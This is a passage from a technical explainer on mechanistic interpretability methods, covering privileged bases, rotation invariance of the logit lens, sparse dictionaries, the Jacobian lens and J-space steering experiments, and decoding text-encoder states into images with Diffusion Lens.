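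They chose kurtosis, which rises when a few entries are much larger than the rest, because it doesn't require a cutoff for "extreme". If features lie along random directions, each one spreads over all the coordinates, and the entries of a hidden state should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. By contrast, a vector with one entry of 20 and 1,279 entries of size 1 has a kurtosis of about 73. The kurtosis of the model's hidden states was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values did line up with the original axes.

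One possible cause of the extreme values was the normalization step. Standard LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, so it treats some directions differently from others. But the extreme values remained when LayerNorm was replaced with a version that does neither. Another possible cause was rounding, because computers store large and small numbers with different precision. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the entire trained model, and its prediction error barely changed.

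They also trained models that applied a fixed random rotation whenever a layer read from the residual stream and reversed the rotation whenever a layer wrote back. These models learned just as well as ordinary ones. When all the layers shared one rotation, the extreme values disappeared from the stream but appeared in the coordinates the layers used internally. When every read and write had a different rotation, only small traces of the extreme values remained. The layers evidently produce the special coordinates together, and only when they all compute in the same basis.

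The remaining candidate was the optimizer, Adam, which is standard for training language models. Adam scales the step for each weight by the size of that weight's recent gradients, so it favors the axes in which the computer stores the weights. Elhage and colleagues named Adam only as the most likely cause, but a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the idea on a model with 12 million parameters. Training the model with plain stochastic gradient descent, which has no such scaling, gave a residual stream without a privileged basis.

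An extreme value on one coordinate may therefore reflect how the model was trained more than it reflects the input. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models to remove such values, so that 4 bits are enough to store each number.

### Rotating the whole model or only one layer

The logit lens takes dot products between a state and the token vectors rather than reading coordinates one by one, and a dot product stays the same when both vectors rotate together. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that rotating a whole transformer, weights included, leaves its outputs exactly the same if the model uses RMS normalization.

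For the lens, the proof takes one line. Let $R$ be the rotation, so that the state becomes $Rh$ and the unembedding becomes $W_U R^\top$. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it makes no difference whether one normalizes before or after rotating. The new logits are

$$W_U R^\top \, \mathrm{norm}(Rh) = W_U R^\top R \, \mathrm{norm}(h) = W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h)$$

because $R^\top$ undoes $R$. The learned factors in the normalization would spoil this, but one can multiply them into the next matrix beforehand. LayerNorm needs one more adjustment because, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues build the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which makes the result exact again.

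The logit lens assumes that different layers encode the same information along the same directions, but it doesn't assume that the axes of the residual stream mean anything. If the directions differ between layers, the lens can pick the wrong token. For example, if token A has the vector (1, 0), token B has the vector (0, 1), and normalization is ignored, a middle-layer state of (2, 0) gives logits of 2 and 0, so the lens gives A a probability of 0.88. If the remaining layers then rotate the state by 90 degrees, to (0, 2), the model outputs B with the same probability that the lens wrongly gave A.

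Rotating the entire model by 90 degrees would not change this. The middle state would become (0, 2) and the vector for A would become (0, 1), so the lens would still give A 0.88. The error comes from the rotation between the middle and last layers.

Oskin's 12-layer model has the same problem, which Oskin attributes to the lack of a privileged basis. In the middle of that model, decoding accuracy was only 0.05 to 0.08 with the raw unembedding and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear map for each layer. But arbitrary axes don't impair the logit lens as long as every layer uses the same ones. The lack of a privileged basis at most makes it easier for layers to end up using different axes.

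The example also leaves open what the turn means. Suppose A is "hot", B is "cold" and the prompt asks for the opposite of "hot". The turn might be the step that finds the opposite, in which case A was a good description of the middle state. But if the later layers turn every state this way whatever the prompt, the middle layer probably just stores "cold" along a different direction. The two vectors are the same in both cases, so one has to check what the later layers do with other states to tell the cases apart.

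It is hard to measure how much the axes change in practice. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted to shrink models by rotating the states onto the directions in which they vary most and deleting the rest. They had planned to use one rotation for the whole model, but the states at different layers were not aligned, so each layer needed its own. This fits the drift in covariance that Belrose and colleagues measured. But the directions of greatest variation can also change because a layer adds new information, even if the information already in the stream keeps the same directions.

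Using separate rotations required an extra matrix between layers to convert the stream from one set of axes to the next, and this matrix could not be merged into the existing weights. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix, so any change of axes between layers has to come from the updates that the layers add, such as (−2, 2) in the example.

*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) provides evidence of stability, finding that the values of individual coordinates are strongly continuous from layer to layer. Some continuity is expected because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. A coordinate can also keep nearly the same value while later layers use it differently, so continuity alone does not show that the encoding stays the same.

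### Words are not a coordinate system

According to Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, the hidden state of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has 2,880 dimensions, while its vocabulary has 201,088 tokens. A basis for that space needs exactly 2,880 vectors. Gemma-2-2B has 256,000 tokens for 2,304 dimensions. With so many more token vectors than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write a hidden state as a weighted sum of them.

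The three-token example from earlier shows that a reading can depend on the choice of basis. The vectors were (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "France" and (−1, −1) for "the", and the middle state was (0.5, 2). This state equals 0.5 × Paris + 2 × France. It also equals 1.5 × France − 0.5 × the, which doesn't involve Paris. Both sums are exact and use two tokens. An analyst can exclude the second by forbidding negative weights, but that rule doesn't come from the network.

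The logits are the same whichever sum of token vectors we use to describe the state, so its dot product with "France" is always 2. But a logit measures how well the state matches a token's vector, not how much of that token the state contains, because other tokens in the state also affect the logit when their vectors aren't at right angles to that token's vector.

Similarity between tokens is even less certain, because the model's predictions can't be used to determine which similarities are right. Suppose we add the vector (3, 3) to all three token vectors, so that they become (4, 3), (3, 4) and (2, 2). The logits of the middle state change from 0.5, 2 and −2.5 to 8, 9.5 and 5. Each rises by 7.5, so the softmax returns the same probabilities. But the cosine similarity between "Paris" and "France" rises from 0 to 0.96, and the one between "Paris" and "the" from −0.71 to 0.99.

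Stretching the space causes the same problem. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, following earlier work by Park and colleagues, shifts all the token vectors and then multiplies them by an invertible matrix, changing the states to match so that the logit differences stay the same. It does this to find coordinates in which distances and angles reflect meaning. This choice of how to measure similarity needs a separate justification.

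*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that probes and steering vectors respond differently to such a change. Suppose a probe reads a concept with the weights (1, 1), and a steering vector (1, 1) adds it, so their cosine similarity is 1. If the first coordinate is then measured in units a tenth as large, its values become ten times bigger. The steering vector becomes (10, 1), but the probe has to become (0.1, 1) to give the same scores. Their cosine similarity drops to 0.2, although neither does anything different. Pure rotations preserve this similarity. Some methods for finding directions avoid the problem. For example, taking the difference between the average states for two groups of inputs requires no measure of length or angle. Principal component analysis does require one, because it ranks directions by how much the states vary along them.

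### Long vectors and common words

A token can also top a lens's list because its vector is long. As Miyashita notes, a logit is the length of the state times the length of the token's vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the state is (0.6, 0.8), the vector for "zebra" is also (0.6, 0.8), and the vector for "the" is (3, 0). The state points in the same direction as the vector for "zebra", which gets a logit of 1, but "the" gets 1.8. "The" is the right answer if the question is what the model would output, though "zebra" may be a better answer to what the state represents. Ranking tokens by cosine would put "zebra" first, but that ranking would depend on the shift in the previous example.

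Miyashita instead looked for a smaller set of directions within the unembedding matrix, using singular value decomposition. This method finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how strongly they affect the logits. It yields only as many directions as there are dimensions, and each has its own list of tokens. In GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest direction favored punctuation and common words such as "and", "the" and "to", so even a small component in that direction raises the logits of many common tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest favored old English spellings with the long s, as in "Monfieur". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the strongest direction had 5.9 times as much effect as the next one, compared with 1.9 times in GPT-OSS-120B.

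Miyashita goes too far in calling these directions the fundamental axes of vocabulary selection, because adding the same vector to every token's vector changes the decomposition without changing any probability. In the three-token example, adding (3, 3) raises the ratio between the two strengths from 1.7 to 7.5. Differences between models in this ratio may therefore be weak evidence of how they choose words.

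### Learned dictionaries

If neither the coordinates nor the tokens make good axes, one can learn a set of directions from the hidden states themselves. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The autoencoder approximates each state as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

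where $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are the learned directions, and the strengths $f_i$ are never negative and mostly zero. There are usually more directions than dimensions, to make room for features in superposition.

A dictionary of this kind removes the dependence on the original axes. If we rotate every hidden state and the directions $d_i$ in the same way, the dictionary is equally good and the strengths stay the same. Favoring sums that use few vectors also reduces the ambiguity of having too many of them.

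That preference is still an assumption, and it can merge features that people would keep separate. Suppose a network represents "red" and "square" along two perpendicular directions of length 1, and they always occur together, each at strength 1. A dictionary with both directions needs a total strength of 2 to represent them, while a dictionary with a single "red square" direction halfway between them needs only 1.41. A common form of training penalizes total strength, so it would favor the single direction even if the network computes the two features separately.

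The dictionary also depends on how one measures error. Training usually minimizes the squared distance between the state and its reconstruction, so stretching one coordinate gives errors along it more weight and can change the dictionary's directions. Training a separate dictionary for each layer does not establish which feature at layer 10 corresponds to which feature at layer 11, so it remains unclear whether the layers share axes.

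Researchers still have to label the directions, and they often do this by looking at the text that activates each one most, the same procedure that misled people about BERT. A sparse direction may well fit its label better than a random one does, but a list of top examples from one dataset can't establish that.

Finally, a direction's effect may not be proportional to its strength. In a purely linear network, doubling a feature would double its effects. But suppose a later neuron subtracts 3 from the feature's strength and then applies ReLU. The neuron outputs 0 at a strength of 2 and 1 at a strength of 4, so doubling the feature switches it on. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues on these grounds that directions alone are not enough to describe what a network computes.

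## Does the Jacobian lens read the middle layers better?

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how the later layers respond to a small change in the hidden state. The logit lens skips those layers, and the tuned lens is trained to predict what they will add. Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

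*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, applies the logit lens and the J-lens to the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4b, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spider" is an intermediate concept here, because the prompt doesn't mention it and the answer doesn't have to. In the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29. In the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it.

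### Averaging derivatives over many contexts

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this one, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which entry $i$ of the final state changes as entry $j$ of the state at layer $\ell$ changes. Attention carries information forward, so a change at token position $t$ can affect the final state at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. The J-lens averages over all of these effects:

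$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read a hidden state, one multiplies it by this matrix and applies the model's own normalization and unembedding:

$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

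The Jacobian for a single prompt depends on how the model uses a concept in that prompt. Strengthening "France" in the hidden state may raise the score of "Paris" when the prompt is about capitals, or of "French" when it is about languages. Averaging the Jacobian over enough unrelated text gives each of these uses little weight. Gurnee and colleagues argue that what remains is a direction's general tendency to make the model say a certain word, now or later.

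Each token $w$ has a J-lens vector, $v_w = J_\ell^\top W_U[w]$. Apart from normalization, the token's score is the dot product of this vector with the hidden state. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that $v_w$ is also, to a first approximation, the best direction for steering, because a small step along it raises the token's average score more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

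### The algorithm and its cost

For each prompt, the algorithm runs the model forward once, then backward once for every dimension of the final state. The backward pass for dimension $i$ computes how the sum of that entry over all positions depends on the hidden state at every layer and position. Averaging over source positions gives row $i$ of the matrix for all layers at once. The last step averages the matrices over the prompts. (The algorithm adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. With sequences of equal length, this only multiplies the matrix by a constant, which the normalization removes.)

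Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 4,096 dimensions, this would require about 4.1 million backward passes, one per dimension for each sequence, though they can run in batches. *jspace-lenses*, a set of ready-made lenses for open models, estimates $J$ from 32 random projections per prompt, which takes less computation. If $r$ is a random vector whose entries are 1 or −1, one backward pass gives $r^\top J$. Multiplying this on the left by $r$ gives $r r^\top J$, which equals $J$ on average.

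Ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, and more data brought only modest gains. Once the matrices exist, a readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer before the unembedding. *Anthropic's J-lens: a research engineer's analysis* found that monitoring GPT-2 medium during text generation adds almost no overhead if it uses a small dictionary of directions.

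Gurnee and colleagues also tried other ways of computing the lens. Taking derivatives of the second-to-last layer's state instead of the final one helped slightly in finding intermediate concepts, possibly because the last layer is too specialized in adjusting next-token probabilities. They made the second-to-last layer the default for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another variant, they held the attention patterns fixed, so that a change in the state could alter what attention moves but not which positions it draws from. Holding the patterns fixed could increase the effect of ablating lens directions. Using medians instead of means, or a different selection of text, made little difference.

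### Why a derivative differs from a regression

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains how a regression differs from a derivative in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). A regression estimates what the final state usually looks like when the current state points toward France. A derivative measures what the model would become more likely to say if the current state pointed slightly more toward France. That change is too small to set off further processing, so the derivative should reveal what the state already contains.

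Suppose a layer has one coordinate for France and one for Paris, and the later layers look up capitals by adding 2 to the Paris coordinate whenever the France coordinate exceeds 0.5. At this layer, the France coordinate is 0 in half of all contexts and 1 in the other half, and the Paris coordinate is always 0. In a regression, each unit of France at this layer predicts 2 units of Paris in the final state. The regression therefore maps a state with 1 unit of France to one with 1 unit of France and 2 of Paris, so the readout is "Paris".

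The derivative measures what changes when the France coordinate rises from, say, 1 to 1.01. The later layers look up the capital either way, so the Paris coordinate stays the same and the residual stream just carries 0.01 more France to the end. A rise from 0 to 0.01 doesn't trigger the lookup, so it also leaves the Paris coordinate unchanged. The average Jacobian therefore leaves the state as it is, and the readout is "France". Real networks rarely contain such clean switches, so some of the later computation affects the J-lens readout too.

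*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the J-lens comes from the model's own derivatives and, unlike the tuned lens, is not fitted to a decoding objective. Its failures can therefore also provide information about the model's architecture.

### Three lenses on the same prompts

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues put together six sets of prompts whose intermediate concepts they knew in advance. The sets covered facts that take two steps to recall, associations, multilingual prompts, the order of arithmetic operations, rhyming poetry and typos. Each intermediate concept was a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They applied each lens at one chosen position in each prompt and counted a concept as recovered if it ranked among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. They combined the results for different values of $k$ into one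 score, which would be 1 for a lens that always ranked the concept first.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and associations but substantial for the other four sets. The tuned lens scored lower than both, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token was only a period or a line break.

One two-step prompt had the intermediate concept "Mars" and the answer "red". The J-lens showed "color" in the early middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 (Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of the network's depth) it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" at every layer from 38 onward. It sometimes ranked intermediate concepts below predictions of the output.

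In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and without the constant term its readouts almost match the logit lens's. So the tuned lens predicts better at those depths because it adds the same vector to every state.

The tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens was the worst. Through most of the network, the J-lens had a higher KL divergence from the model's output than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's poor predictions as an advantage, because a lens that anticipates the output can hide the steps that lead to it. But a random matrix would also predict badly, so the evidence that the J-lens shows those steps has to come from the recovery scores and the interventions.

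### Changing the answer by changing the concept

Gurnee and colleagues ablated each lens's vector for the intermediate concept and measured the change in the model's output using KL divergence. On two-step facts, ablating the J-lens vector changed the output about twice as much as ablating either of the other vectors.

They also swapped concepts. Let $V$ be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of a source token and a target token. The swap is

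$$h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right), \qquad c = V^{+} h$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ finds the two coefficients that best describe the state in terms of these vectors, which are rarely at right angles. Then $\sigma$ swaps the coefficients. A state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of the state at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

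Swapping "spider" for "ant" along the Jacobian lens's vectors changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the matching answer the top prediction 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the vectors of the other two lenses succeeded substantially less often. Barez and colleagues slightly overstate this difference when they describe those lenses as largely useless for interventions, because earlier researchers had already used logit lens directions to change two-step answers.

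The swap might work only because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8", so that swapping the animals also swaps the answers. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping either the animals or the answers in different ranges of layers. If so, the two swaps should take effect at the same depth. Instead, swapping the intermediate concept (here, the animal) took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth. Nanda considers this good evidence, but found that the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

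Other cases are harder to explain away. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens showed "fight" before Sonnet 4.5 had begun the second line, which ended in "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the intervention also changed an earlier word to suit the new rhyme. On the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 ranked first in Opus 4.5's readout at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that each number affected the result at the depth where it ranked first.

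### The J-space

Like the token vectors, the J-lens vectors are too numerous to give a state a unique decomposition. Gurnee and colleagues narrow the possible decompositions by allowing only a few vectors at a time and no negative weights. They define the J-space as the set of points that can be built this way from $k$ vectors, where $k$ is usually at most 25.

Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace. Suppose the lens vectors are the three token vectors from earlier, (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "France" and (−1, −1) for "the", and $k = 1$. The J-space then consists of three rays from the origin, so it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum. The nearest point in the J-space to the state (0.5, 2) is (0, 2), which Gurnee and colleagues call the state's J-space component. This component accounts for 94% of the state's squared length, and (0.5, 0) is left over.

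In Claude, the share is much smaller. About 25 lens vectors are typically active at once in the middle layers, and together they explain at most 10% of the variance of the hidden states beyond what the same number of random vectors would explain.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this small part has a disproportionate effect. They built a vector for each concept without using the lens, by recording the hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracting the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. The J-space component typically accounted for 6–7% of such a vector's variance. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item, using either the J-space components of the two items' vectors or the rest of those vectors.

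They ran a similar test on 90 two-step questions, building the vector for each intermediate concept from other prompts that implied it. The J-space component held 10–15% of the variance. In the table, a success means the new item reached the model's top five outputs in the naming task, or the matching answer came first in the two-step task.

| Vectors used for the swap | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
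|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers test whether the remainder works by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space. When they prevent that, the remainder's effect nearly vanishes.

The naming results are less striking than they look. The J-lens selects directions that make the model say particular words, so we would expect changing them to alter which word it says. The researchers also scaled all the vectors in the naming task to the same length. A component with 6–7% of the variance has about a quarter of the full vector's length, so scaling made it almost four times stronger relative to the remainder than it naturally is. The results therefore show how much effect each direction has per unit of length,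 not how much of the model's normal behavior it accounts for. The two-step questions are better evidence, because the model never says the swapped concept, only something that follows from it. But on those questions, swapping the remainder still worked 28% of the time.

### What kind of average is it?

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, connect the J-lens to regression. Let $f(h)$ be the average final state at the current and later positions, as a function of the current hidden state. If hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, then a result by the statistician Charles Stein implies that

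$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\, \mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side is the matrix that least-squares regression would find. In that case, the J-lens would be the best linear prediction of the model's average future state.

This would remove the difference in the capitals example, where the regression gave a slope of 2 from France to Paris and the average derivative was 0. Suppose the France coordinate were Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, both 0.5. Many states would then lie near the threshold, where a small increase does trigger the lookup. Both slopes would be about 1.6, so the J-lens would read "Paris" too. So if a regression on the same target skips to the answer and the J-lens doesn't, the reason must be that real hidden states aren't Gaussian.

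In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object to the Gaussian argument because hidden states have heavy tails, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues count departures from a Gaussian as a source of error, and they found that in Qwen3-8B this error shrinks toward the output. A result from Gurnee and colleagues also suggests caution. When they used Stein's argument to build vectors for multi-token words, the resulting lens sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

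Averaging can also erase a direction that matters in every context. Suppose the later layers turn a two-dimensional part of the state by +90 degrees in half of all contexts and by −90 degrees in the other half. The mean map is

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The information passes through at full strength in each context, but the J-lens shows none of it. If the turns were +60 and −60 degrees, the J-lens would show it at half strength.

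Ostrow and colleagues turn this into a general rule. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they write the strength with which the average Jacobian passes it on as a product:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the response to a small push along $v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the response is the same at every later token and falls toward 0 if it keeps changing direction from token to token. The context coherence $\rho_c$ measures the same consistency across contexts. With the turns of 60 degrees, $a$ and $\rho_\tau$ are 1 and $\rho_c$ is 0.5, so the product is 0.5. By this account, the J-lens favors information that stays relevant for many tokens, such as a document's topic, over information such as a word's grammatical type. It also misses concepts whose effects depend on a rule in the context, such as "today is opposite day".

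None of the three factors depends on how much the states vary along a direction, so the theory fits the small variance of the J-space but would fit a large one equally well.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the rule on two-layer transformers that predicted sequences generated by three independent hidden variables, varying one factor at a time. When the variables differed in magnitude, the strongest directions of the J-lens matched them in the predicted order in every training run. When they differed in lag coherence, the order was right in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. Results for context coherence were noisier. They also compared the average Jacobian with 768 individual Jacobians in each of four real language models, and found that the average did not resemble the individual ones, but they did not test the rule on a language model.

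Their analysis suggests a family of variants. An ω-J-lens gives later positions weights that oscillate at a chosen frequency, so it picks up information that changes quickly from token to token, perhaps including syntax. To handle differences between contexts, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight matrices with weights that can be negative. If the two 90-degree turns fell into different clusters, weights of 1 and −1 would stop them from canceling, but the combined map would then turn half of the states the wrong way.

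### How much comes from later tokens?

Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's advantage to its counting effects on later tokens. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, the model retrieves facts about Jordan at his name, including basketball, before later words determine which fact it will need. "Basketball" is an unlikely next token there, so the logit lens may rank it low. But strengthening the representation of basketball at that point makes the model more likely to say "basketball" later, and the J-lens counts that effect. Gurnee and colleagues' tests support Nanda's explanation, because versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly.

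Those tests may understate how well the restricted versions work, as Nanda acknowledges. They count a concept as recovered if the lens finds it at any layer, so a lens that finds it only near the end scores the same as one that finds it early. For each prompt, Yan and colleagues counted the combinations of layer and position where the intermediate concept ranked in the top ten, which gives higher scores for both breadth and early recovery. They also measured the energy of each pair of positions, the squared size of the Jacobian from one to the other. A small share of pairs held most of the energy. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or a close neighbor. Others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or received information from many earlier ones.

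They then rebuilt the J-lens for Qwen3-8B using only selected pairs. The table gives the average counts for two of the six tasks and for all six together.

| Pairs of positions included | Two-step facts | Order of operations | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.6 | 12.8 | 18.7 |
| Top 20% by energy | 16.4 | 17.4 | 22.1 |
| Top 1% by energy | 13.3 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 13.3 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
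| Later positions only | 16.8 | 6.2 | 15.0 |

For two-step facts, effects on later positions alone work as well as the full lens, which fits the basketball example. For the order of operations, the lens's success comes entirely from effects on the same position. Removing later positions lowers the lens's count by only about 9% on average, so Nanda's explanation seems right for some tasks but not in general. The table has no row for the logit lens, so it doesn't show how much of the J-lens's lead over that lens comes from later tokens. Discarding the weaker 80% of pairs raised the average by 18%, which suggests that most pairs add more noise than information.

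### Results on other models

Nanda's team replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens computed from only 25 prompts. They also found that on ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and unexpected line breaks, the J-lens often gave Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. The Claude experiments had not shown this. Steering against these tokens made the model worse at working out the context, but Nanda calls the result preliminary because steering can also damage the model's performance more generally. Nanda considers the J-lens good for generating hypotheses but weaker for confirming them.

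Other tests are less favorable. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post, reports that the J-lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. This may not contradict the results on Claude. The test may have measured how well each lens predicts the model's own next token, since the logit lens's ranks became nearly perfect toward the output, and the J-lens is worst at predicting that token in Claude too. GPT-2 also keeps much the same coordinates from layer to layer, so the J-lens has less to correct. The post found that a constant term shared by both lenses favors common words, but removing it didn't change which lens did better.

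*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports mixed results for language models that receive images through an adapter, a network that turns image patches into vectors the model can process. It tested whether a lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on patches showing dogs but not on patches showing cats. In one model, the J-lens did this from the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50. In three Qwen models, the J-lens did poorly, and the logit lens was better in the late layers.

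In Claude, the J-lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack concepts the model could put into words or the lens fails to read them. An experiment they ran without the lens suggests something does change at that depth. They blended the input embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the hidden state shifted gradually with the blend, but from about layer 38 onward, it switched sharply from one country to the other.

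The lens probably contributes to the noise as well. Yan and colleagues found that its approximation errors are largest in early layers, where the most computation remains. *U-Space* (2026) describes a variant called the R-Lens, which changes the backward pass to limit the buildup of errors and reads earlier layers more cleanly.

### The workspace claim

According to global workspace theory, the brain's specialized systems work largely in isolation, and information becomes available to consciousness when it enters a limited shared store that many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role in language models. It holds few concepts at a time, the model can report them, and many later computations can use the same vectors. For example, a single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.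 In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first 76 times, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. MLP layers also amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions.

The comparison is loose. A transformer has no clearly separate specialized systems, and no feedback loops within a single pass. Words made of several tokens have no J-lens vector, and many computations don't seem to pass through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. Anthropic invited the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache to comment. According to the summary of their commentary in *J-Space*, they see strong evidence that the model makes selected information globally available, but they also stress that it lacks a body and lasting memories of events.

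Nanda accepts a more modest claim, that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it. Ostrow and colleagues show that some of the evidence for a workspace would follow from the averaging, though they don't argue against a workspace. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" topped the J-lens readout at several layers. A concept that stays active throughout a passage has much the same effect at every token, and the average preserves that kind of information best.

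## What do we learn by steering an activation and decoding the result?

The lenses described so far return words because a language model outputs scores for words. An image classifier outputs scores for class labels, which are too limited to describe a hidden state well. A network trained on ImageNet has labels for many breeds of dog but none for "wet", "far away" or "lit from behind". One alternative is to pass the hidden state to an image generator and look at the picture it produces.

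### Pictures from a text encoder

A text-to-image model has two main parts. A text encoder, usually a transformer, turns the prompt into a vector for each token. A diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those vectors, until a picture remains. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, guided the diffusion model with the states of an earlier layer instead:

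$$I = \mathrm{Diff}\left(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden states at all token positions, and norm is the encoder's final normalization. The method is the logit lens with a generator in place of the unembedding matrix, and it needs no training. Without the normalization, the pictures were meaningless.

Toker and colleagues generated pictures from every fourth layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Deep Floyd, using four random starting points for each prompt. They collected about 66,560 answers from people and GPT-4V to questions such as whether a given object appeared. In Deep Floyd, prompts for a single object usually gave correct pictures between layers 4 and 16 of 24. An object with a color took until layers 16 to 20, and two objects with different colors until layers 20 to 24. Before that, the right things often appeared in the wrong relation, so Toker and colleagues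 call the early states a "bag of concepts". For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on a cloud.

Those results cover only prompts whose final picture was correct. In most categories, 10% to 25% of the final pictures were wrong, and the lens gives some idea of why. With "A green cat and a blue rocket", intermediate layers produced a green cat and a blue rocket separately, but the last layer did not combine them. With "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. For simple prompts, an earlier layer had produced a correct picture in about 80% of the failures.

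A correct picture from an early layer is fairly good evidence that the state contains the information, since a generator is unlikely to produce a blue rocket by chance, although checking several layers makes a chance match more likely than checking only the last. A wrong picture is harder to interpret. The generator learned to decode final-layer states, so an earlier layer could already encode which color belongs to which object in a form that the generator can't use. Because of this representational drift, the "bag of concepts" may partly reflect the generator's limits.

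### Isolating a single attention head

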